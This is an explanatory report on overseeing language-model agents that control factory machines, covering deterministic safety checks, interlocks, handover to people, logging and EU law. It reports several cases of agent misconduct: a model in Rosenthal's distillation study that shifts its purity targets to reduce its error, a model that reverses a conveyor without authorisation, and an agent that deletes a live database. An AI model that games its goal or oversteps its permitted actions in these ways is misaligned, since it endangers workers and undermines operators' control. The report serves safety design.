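Suppose the oven agent makes 1,000 temperature decisions without an error. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.997^1000), so an operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. After n decisions without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

For moderate losses, it may be enough to compare the average loss that review prevents with what the review costs. At an error rate of 0.3% and €20,000 per error, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an average of €36 per decision, less than the €50 the review costs. The plant could reasonably stop approving each temperature and check a sample of batches instead.

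If an agent gains authority based on its record of errors, a careless reviewer can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors records 12, while one who catches 10% records two. Unless the missed errors come to light later, the agent with the careless reviewer appears to make one-sixth as many errors and gains authority sooner. To prevent this, someone else could recheck a random sample of approved proposals, or the plant could add a few deliberately wrong proposals and count how many the reviewer catches.

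A record also applies only to the system that produced it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends evaluating the model together with the software around it, such as its memory and checks, because a change to either can alter the results. If the oven agent makes ten decisions a day and gets a new model every six months, its record never exceeds about 1,800 decisions.

An agent's performance on ordinary work is weak evidence of how it will handle unusual situations. Köhle and colleagues' orchestrator, for instance, was reliable on routine orders but usually failed when one module had only defective blocks. The plant could test such faults in a digital twin before extending an agent's authority, but it can test only the faults that someone thinks of.

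A record of good performance is almost useless for judging the risk of rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a fire less than once in 100,000 decisions, the plant would need about 300,000 decisions without a fire. At ten a day, that would take 82 years. Zhang notes that safety standards for control systems assume logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively, which isn't possible for an agent that reasons in open-ended language. One alternative is to place the agent above conventional components that engineers can analyse exhaustively, so that preventing a fire doesn't depend on the agent's record.

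## Technical limits between the model and the machine

Engineers can place barriers of conventional software and hardware between an agent and a machine, so that preventing harm doesn't depend on the agent alone. The protection this gives depends on what each barrier tests. Suppose the shift leader at the bracket plant writes, "Thick brackets next, so give oven 2 a bit more." The agent proposes raising the oven's target temperature from 185 to 195 degrees.

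### One command, seven steps

The table follows this proposal from the model to the oven and back.

| Step | What happens | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Software looks up whether this agent may change this setting | The oven agent changes the paint line | A bad value for a setting the agent may change |
| Range and rate of change | Software compares 195 with the permitted 170 to 200 degrees, and the 10-degree step with the largest permitted step | 285 in place of 185 | 195 in place of 190 |
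| Validity in the current state | Software checks that the oven is working and empty | Heating an oven during maintenance | A false status message |
| Simulation | A digital twin calculates what the new temperature would do | A permitted temperature that would burn this paint | Anything the twin leaves out, such as damp brackets |
| Human release | A person sees the change and approves or rejects it | A change that makes no sense for this batch | A plausible mistake, especially on a busy shift |
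| Execution | Software sends the approved command once and reads the value back from the PLC | A lost or repeated command | A heater that doesn't respond |
| Independent sensor | A separate thermometer measures the oven | A broken heater or a drifting control sensor | A wrong target that the oven reaches perfectly |

Range checks are the easiest to build. *APEXA* (2026) describes a set of them for motors at a synchrotron, a large research machine that produces X-rays. Before any motor command runs, server code tests for a triggered limit switch, a target outside the set limits, a move across more than half the range, excessive speed and excessive duration. The tests run outside the model, so they work the same way whichever model sends the command.

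Checking the current state takes more knowledge of the job. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) gives each robot task a contract with three kinds of condition. A contract for oven 2 might require the last batch to be out before heating starts, require the door to stay closed throughout, and end the task if a fan fails. Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory used a simpler method, hiding functions that made no sense at that moment.

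The result of a state check can also go out of date. Someone might load the oven while the supervisor is reading the proposal, so the software should repeat the check just before it sends the command. Xia and colleagues waited up to 10 seconds for a cloud-based model to make a decision. They used the model only when the machines could pause or when new events wouldn't affect the decision.

### Why a second model is a different kind of check

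Conventional software can run permission, range and state checks deterministically, so the same input always gives the same answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that when the model picks an action from a fixed list and a separate program allows or denies it, persuasive wording can't change the decision, because the program ignores the wording. This holds only if the program is correct and every command has to pass through it.

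A second language model used as a reviewer does read the wording, so text that misled the first model could easily mislead the second. The reviewer may also judge the same command differently from one day to the next. In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, adding such a reviewer made matters worse.

A reviewing model can still be useful because it may detect a problem that no rule covers. For example, it might flag that "a bit more" could refer to baking time, and the software could pass that warning to the shift leader. But the model's approval shouldn't override a failed deterministic check.

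### Passing every check with the wrong meaning

Suppose the shift leader meant a longer bake, because 195 degrees discolours the thin edges of these brackets. The agent is allowed to change the temperature, 195 is within the range, and the oven is empty. The twin predicts that the paint will harden, but it doesn't model colour. The supervisor on duty, who didn't write the request, thinks the change is reasonable for thick brackets and approves it. The PLC accepts the value, and the thermometer confirms 195 degrees.

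Every check worked as intended, but the shift leader could have caught the mistake from a read-back such as "Oven 2: 195 degrees instead of 185. Baking time stays at 20 minutes." The read-back has to go to the person who made the request and include the setting that didn't change.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, measured a similar failure in a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Every five minutes, a language model chose purity targets for the products at the top and bottom of the column. A deterministic gate then simulated the next 30 minutes on a copy of the column and checked the result against nine limits.

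The model's instructions were to minimise the error, but they did not define it. Rosenthal meant the distance from the original purity target, but a model can also reduce the error by moving the target to wherever the column has drifted. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the model did this in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. With the gate, the early steps of the drift passed all nine checks because each step was harmless for the next 30 minutes.

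The gate intervened once the drift approached a limit. This cut the error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8 on Rosenthal's scale, but the column didn't return to its original purity within the hour. The gate replaced each blocked target with the last one it had accepted, which had already drifted. Adding one instruction to clarify the goal eliminated the drift in all ten repeat runs, even without the gate.

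Safety limits can also be too tight. Of the 590 proposals the gate blocked in the main test, 534 failed because the normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point, it rejected the correct target at the first step, which ended all 50 runs. Operators who saw such blocks all day would probably start to ignore them, so engineers should leave a margin between normal targets and limits.

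An agent's commands can also be safe but control the process worse than if there were no agent. Without the gate, the agent's error in holding the column steady against disturbances was about ten times that of a conventional controller. The agent did better only when the column had to move to a new operating point.

The twin in Rosenthal's gate was an exact copy of the simulated plant. A real twin always differs somewhat from its plant, so a gate that relies on one would let some harmful commands through and block some good ones.

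### What Xia's tests counted as success

Xia's dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes a three-layer system with language-model agents at the top, a digital twin in the middle and the plant at the bottom. The model receives the twin's event log and outputs a command and a reason for it.

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
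|---|---|---|
| 50 production tasks in ordinary language | The plan ran without errors and achieved the task | 88% |
| 100 situations during production | The command matched a reference command | 81% with GPT-4o |
| A simulated mixing process | Researchers judged only whether the approach worked at all | No score |

Across the 100 situations, GPT-4o was right in every routine case but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors. The percentages imply that it handled about 13 of 32 exceptions correctly.

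In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The reference command was to alert the supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. The model's command was well formed and would probably have passed permission and range checks. A technician might well have tried the same thing, but it would be dangerous if someone were reaching into the belt. Xia and colleagues give a milder example from their earlier tests, in which `wait(5)` runs without error but does nothing for a stuck workpiece.

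Extra training on pairs of events and correct commands raised GPT-4o's score to 100% and three smaller models' scores to between 95% and 97%. A fifth model reached only 45%, and its score on exceptions fell from 19% to 9%. Exceptions are often unexpected, and Xia warns that such training makes sense only if engineers know which situations to expect, because it changes how a model responds to every input.

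All these tests took place in a laboratory or in simulation, and people monitored the production line throughout. Xia concludes that the systems work best as assistants whose decisions people can review and override. The digital twin in this design supplies information and relays commands, but it doesn't test each command in advance. Xia leaves this testing to future work.

### Test, reject and try again

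*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a framework that tests commands in advance. One agent proposes an action, a simulation tests it, and a validation agent either accepts it or reports which limit the action broke. Another agent adds that report to a new prompt, and the first agent tries again.

In the first experiment, the "plant" was a randomly generated map of numbered states, with arrows showing the permitted moves between them. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. A plan was valid if every move followed an arrow, so validity did not depend on temperature, time or physical damage.

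| Model | Valid at the first attempt | Valid after up to five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 61% |

These are averages over ten map sizes with 20 maps each, although the paper's abstract mentions only 180 maps. The record of corrections also has a gap, because it shows none for GPT-4o mini on the smallest maps, where the model went from 75% to 100%.

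Feedback helped most when the model was already good at the task. Models often repeated routes that the check had rejected, even though the new prompt included an instruction to avoid them. A conventional search algorithm would find the shortest route every time, so the experiment is better evidence for checking and correcting plans than for using a language model to find routes.

The second experiment used two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target. An action was valid if it moved the average closer to the target and gave each heater between 0 and 0.3 watts. With a target of 40 degrees, one heater at 60 degrees and the other at 20 would satisfy this test. In one example, the model split the power equally and overheated the heater that was already hotter.

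On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry. Its decisions took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 on the digital twin. The real heaters kept running while the model worked, so its readings went out of date and it needed more corrections.

The published prompts show some weak points in the checking. A language model had to predict the temperatures itself, and in one comparison its 30-second prediction was 3.3 degrees too high, although the temperature had changed by less than one degree. The validators were also language models. One had to run a range test and repeat the result, but its prompt gave the upper limit as 30, without a unit, while other prompts gave 0.3 watts. The 30 probably means 30% of a one-watt heater, but a single line of code could have done the test without this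 ambiguity.

The framework is supposed to hand control to a person or a cautious fallback program when no attempt passes the check. In the heater experiment, however, the software applied the best action it had found even if that action had failed the check, so the check could improve a command but couldn't block it.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) corrected much of this. In that study, a plan was valid if the simulated plant reached an acceptable state without violating interlocks, operating limits or limits on how fast valves and pumps may move. Conventional code did most of the checking. If no plan passed in time, a separate safety system took over and the run counted as a failure.

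GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs on a simulated chemical reactor, and GPT-4o mini succeeded in 23. On a simulated mixing unit, GPT-4.1 mini handled every fault, while GPT-4o mini often failed when a pump was worn. GPT-4o mini never left out a necessary valve or pump, but it switched on the pump the plan was meant to avoid. A list of permitted devices for each step would block that error. Vyas and colleagues point out that their digital twin can test a plan only against faults that someone has modelled.

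In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) had a model write controller software. Their automatic validation tested whether the code had correct syntax and fitted together with the other files. They note that passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the code does the right thing.

### Safety functions the agent cannot change

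The checks described so far protect production, and any of them can fail. Protecting against fire and injury requires a system that still works when the model, the network and the PLC's ordinary program have all failed.

In the bracket plant, a separate temperature sensor could cut the heater's power at 230 degrees. An interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action, could stop the conveyor whenever someone opens the guard. The belt then could not reverse onto a technician's hand, whatever justification accompanied the model's command. The agent may read the state of these devices, but it should have no connection that lets it change them.

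Separating the limits from the agent also lets an independent body certify them, because it only has to examine a sensor, a relay and a few lines of fixed logic. If the agent could change that logic, the certification would have to cover the agent as well.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions from Level 1 to Level 4. For a function that rarely has to act, Level 3 means it fails fewer than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas studies of language-model agents usually report a few dozen runs. The standard also requires evidence of how engineers design and maintain the function.

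Other standards apply the same approach to particular fields. IEC 61511 covers the process industries, such as chemicals, and Vyas and Mercangöz list it among the standards that agents in regulated plants will have to meet. ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the safety-related controls of machines. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, which must override all other functions. Resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine.

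After an interlock trips, restarting the line should require a person at the machine who can see why it stopped. An agent that is good at working around faults might otherwise treat the tripped interlock as one more fault and try to restart the line.

These systems protect people and equipment, but they can't judge whether a command makes sense. For example, a cut-off set at 230 degrees won't protect paint that burns at 210.

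### What stopping means

A machine keeps running after its agent is switched off, because the PLC still works towards the last target it received. That target may be wrong, like the drifted targets in Rosenthal's column, so the plant needs a fixed set of values to return to when an agent stops.

A safe state is one in which the plant can remain without endangering anyone, even if nobody makes another decision for a while. For a flat conveyor, this usually means standing still with the power off. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting power at once, braking before cutting power, and stopping with the power left on. An emergency stop must use one of the first two. Stopping a conveyor may not be enough, because brackets that stop inside a hot oven keep baking until someone turns off the heat.

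A chemical reaction can keep producing heat after the pumps stop, and cutting all power could also stop the cooling. In one of Vyas and colleagues' simulated faults, deposits gradually weakened the reactor's cooling. The cooling valve opened towards its limit, but the temperature kept rising. The agent recovered by reducing the feed, which lowered both the heat from the reaction and the reactor's output.

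Shutting down such a plant completely takes a sequence of steps, such as stopping the feed while cooling and stirring continue. Stopping halfway through can be more dangerous than finishing. A stop button for the agent should therefore start a prepared shutdown in the conventional control system, which can run without the model.

### Handing control back to a person

Manual operation stays usable only if it doesn't depend on the agent, so the operator's ordinary screen has to work when the model or the network is down. Taking over should be a single action that removes the agent's write access and cancels its waiting commands, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. The system also needs to notify the other agents that a person has taken over, or the scheduler may keep sending brackets to an oven that the person is trying to cool.

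Switching from the agent to manual control shouldn't disturb the process. Suppose the agent is running a heater at 70% power, while the manual control is still set to 40% from its last use. An operator who took over would suddenly cut the power to 40%. Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which manual control starts at the agent's current setting and the operator adjusts it from there.

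The agent also has to give up early enough for the operator to take over. In the earlier example of a batch that would spoil at 10:20, the operator had to decide by 10:08. If the operator needs five minutes to understand the situation, the handover has to happen by 10:03, even if the agent has attempts left. At the handover, the screen should show the oven's current values, the agent's recent changes and the proposals that the checks blocked.

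### From sentence to action in the log

After a spoiled batch, someone has to be able to trace the oven's temperature back to the original request. The table lists the records they would need for oven 2.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 13:02, shift leader: "Thick brackets next, so give oven 2 a bit more" |
| Model | Its version, its instructions and the functions it could use |
| Data the model received | Oven 2 empty, 185 degrees at 13:01 |
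| Proposal and stated reason | Set 195 degrees; "thick brackets need more heat" |
| Checks | Each result, its distance from the limit and the version of the rule or twin |
| Release | 13:04, approved by the supervisor, with a copy of what the screen showed |
| Command | 13:04, PLC target changed from 185 to 195 |
| Result | 13:15, independent thermometer at 195 |

An investigator could see from this that the model turned "a bit more" into a temperature in its proposal, and that someone other than the requester approved it.

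The log should also include blocked proposals. For each block, Rosenthal's gate recorded the limit that triggered it, the distance from each of the nine limits, the rejected target and the replacement. Recalculating the gate's decisions from the logged distances gave the same result for all 1,839 proposals. Runs of the model, however, could turn out differently even with the same settings, so the log has to store the model's original output.

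The model's stated reason is worth keeping, although it may be false. In some of Rosenthal's runs, the model wrote that it was lowering the target to follow the column, so a person reading the reasons could have found the problem before the gate intervened.

Measurements have to be frequent enough to show what happened between decisions. Rosenthal recorded the column's state every five minutes, and in one case the real peak deviation was about 2.7 times the recorded one. An oven could overheat for two minutes between readings without the overheating appearing in such a log.

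The agent must not be able to change or delete these records. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, it would also have deleted any log stored there.

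## What law and official guidance require

When a sentence becomes a harmful command, the law determines who had a duty to prevent the harm. In the European Union, two laws matter most for factories. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines, including those that contain AI. The EU changed how the two laws apply together in July 2026, so older guides to the AI Act are out of date on machinery.

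### When a factory system is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III. The listed uses include managing workers and running critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.

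*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or automates work doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

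The agent that adjusts oven 2 is therefore probably not a safety component, because its purpose is to improve the paint and a separate cut-off protects the plant if the agent fails. An agent that decides when workers may open the oven door would be a safety component, even if its supplier sold it as a productivity tool. The answer is less clear for an oven agent in a plant with no separate cut-off, because a wrong temperature there could start a fire. The definition also mentions property, so a supplier and a regulator could disagree about whether an agent that can only ruin brackets is a safety component.

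Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation doesn't define this behaviour and that the term has caused considerable debate. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after installation, which suggests that it isn't self-evolving. But Liang and colleagues found that an agent that saves notes can still change its behaviour from week to week.

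### What the Digital Omnibus changed for machinery

Under the original AI Act, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly. The Omnibus removed almost all of these direct obligations. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements don't have to reflect Article 26, which sets out the duties of the company that uses the system.

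| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to disclose that a user is dealing with an AI system |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, such as managing workers |
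| 2 August 2028 | The new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, at the latest |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the later dates as a general pause. Still, as of December 2026, the Act's detailed oversight requirements do not yet apply to any factory agent. An Annex III system on the market before December 2027 can stay in use without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change will probably depend on the case.

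### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 concerns design, so it applies mainly to the supplier. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate, the design must let them understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. The design must also let them ignore or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state.

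A button that stops the conveyor would not satisfy Article 14 on its own, because the supervisor must also be able to tell what the agent has changed. The article doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of approvals. It requires oversight to suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so 60 approvals an hour is not automatically illegal, although a supplier would struggle to argue that such oversight is effective.

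The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the "deployer", the employer that uses the system. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Supervisors arguably lack authority if they need a manager's permission to stop the agent, and lack support if they have no time to read its proposals. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

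For AI in machinery, the new machinery requirements will include the content of Article 14 but may not include that of Article 26. General workplace law partly fills this gap. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, whatever technology they use, but it doesn't specify what a person overseeing an AI agent needs.

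### The Machinery Regulation and language interfaces

Several rules in the Machinery Regulation suit a language interface well, although many of them were written with buttons and levers in mind. If one control can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, require confirmation. A chat window can trigger every function available to the agent, and reading the chosen action back to the operator would meet this requirement. However, it is not settled whether a chat window counts as a "control device".

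Control systems must also be built so that faults, logic errors and reasonably foreseeable human mistakes don't create hazards. With a natural-language interface, those mistakes include unclear instructions. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard either, which matters if the model runs in the cloud.

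Further requirements apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy:

- They must stay within their defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe.
- Where relevant, they must tell operators in an understandable way what they are going to do and why.
- If software performs their safety functions, they must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the responsible company keeps for a year.

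The Regulation also requires designers to reduce the supervisor's fatigue and stress as far as possible, partly by avoiding a machine-set work pace and avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. Bainbridge made much the same point about monitoring in 1983. A design that leaves someone watching six quiet production lines all night would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck carrying brackets to the ovens, must work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, and sometimes must do both. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor an accurate view of the machine and warns of danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. These rules don't cover a fixed oven, even if it is also supervised remotely.

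### What the cybersecurity agencies recommend

The most specific official advice on language models in industrial control comes from cybersecurity agencies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

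The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They say language models are typically used in business networks, on data exported from the plant. An agent that changes an oven's temperature operates several levels below those networks.

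The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A plant can have a person approve every command, or bring one in when a value crosses a safety threshold, a second sensor disagrees or the machine changes state.

CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to that network. An assistant that only gives advice can work this way, but an agent that writes settings to a PLC needs access into the network. A plant that follows the guidance would therefore need a strong reason to install such an agent.

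The guidance recommends that a plant decide in advance when poor AI performance should trigger a return to conventional automation or manual control. The plant's incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and its staff should keep their manual skills. Operators should learn to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell which of them issued a command.

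The guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, so a bracket plant could ignore it, although a court might treat it as evidence of good practice. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. Outside the EU, existing safety law also applies to plants that use AI. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable.

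### "Clear line 2"

Suppose the bracket plant installs a new conveyor line in spring 2027, and an integrator connects it to a language-model agent. An operator types "clear line 2", wanting the agent to delete the waiting jobs from the schedule. The agent interprets this as an instruction to empty the belt and raises its speed from zero to maximum. This could make wet brackets collide, ruining the batch, or it could injure a technician who is removing a jammed bracket.

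| Party | What it had to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor manufacturer | Assess foreseeable mistakes and misuse, fit guards and prevent hazardous starts | Whether it had to foresee that someone would add a language model |
| Integrator | Assess the risks of any new machine it creates by combining equipment, and meet a manufacturer's duties for it | Whether connecting the agent made it a manufacturer |
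| Employer | Provide safe equipment and training, and make sure that staff isolate the belt before reaching into it | How much oversight is enough for an agent that isn't high-risk |
| Operator | Take reasonable care, in line with training and instructions | Whether an unclear sentence is careless when the interface invites everyday speech |

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" in the course of business, including an integrator, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Even a purely digital change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it makes certain extra protection necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system.

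An agent that only adjusts the speed of a running belt within the manufacturer's limits probably doesn't meet this definition. An agent that can start the belt might meet it if the plant then needs a light barrier wired into the safety controls. The integrator could also become a manufacturer by combining several machines into a line that works as a whole. A plant that builds such a line for its own use is a manufacturer too.

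Nothing the operator typed should have been able to cause the injury. The control system has to prevent a start while someone is in the danger zone, unless the operator can check that the zone is empty or a warning gives people time to leave. The employer should also have had the technician cut the belt's power first. If both safeguards were missing, the operator's typed sentence was only the last of several causes.

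The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured technician could claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The technician would still have to establish a defect, although courts may presume one in some technically complex cases. It is unclear whether software counts as defective if it misreads a sentence that a colleague might also have misread.

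The directive would not cover the lost batch, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The plant would have to rely on its contracts and national law. CISA and its partners recommend settling each party's role in advance, partly to avoid disputes about liability. They also advise buyers to have suppliers disclose AI features and let the operator disable them. A contract for the bracket line could, for instance, require the integrator to pay for losses if the agent acts without a read-back.

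### When the dialogue log measures the worker

The log that helps an investigator also records every question the operator asked, every unclear instruction and how long they took to approve each proposal. A manager could easily use it to rank staff.

The 1989 framework directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about new technology that affects health and safety. This applies to an agent that moves machinery, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Article 26 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Before using one at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the article itself doesn't require their agreement.

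Software that monitors or evaluates workers' performance is generally high-risk under Annex III. A program that scores operators from the oven agent's logs could therefore be high-risk even if the agent itself is not. The Omnibus moves machinery out of the Act's direct reach, but this doesn't change the program's status, because the exemption covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer couldn't use a voice interface to identify operators who sound annoyed with the agent.

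National law can give workers more power. In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination over technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation board. Dialogue logs that identify individual operators would normally fall under this rule. EU data-protection law also limits how a company can reuse personal data it collected for another purpose.

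A plant could agree with its staff that only accident investigators may see named entries and that managers see totals for the whole shift. This would also protect the quality of the log, because operators who expect to be ranked have a reason to ask fewer questions and approve proposals faster, which would make the agent more dangerous.

### Does oversight make the operator a scapegoat?

Some critics argue that a duty of human oversight mainly provides someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the company and the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A supervisor who had one minute to review each proposal could be blamed for "clear line 2" because their signature on the approval would be the easiest evidence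 to find.

On paper, the law puts most of the duties on parties other than the supervisor. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires an employer to give overseers authority and support. The Machinery Regulation requires that foreseeable human errors not lead to hazards. The 1989 workplace safety directive states that workers' own safety obligations don't affect the principle of the employer's responsibility. An employer that gives a supervisor a title but no time or power has therefore probably failed in its own duty, even if it has the supervisor's signature.

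This reply is weaker for lost batches than for injuries, because safety law doesn't stop a company from disciplining an operator over ruined brackets, and contracts between companies rarely protect their staff. It is also weaker for machinery than for other high-risk AI, because the Commission doesn't have to carry Article 26 over into the new rules. Even where the duties are clear, an operator may struggle to prove that meaningful control was impossible. A log of what the screen showed, how many requests were waiting and how long the operator had to answer would provide that evidence.
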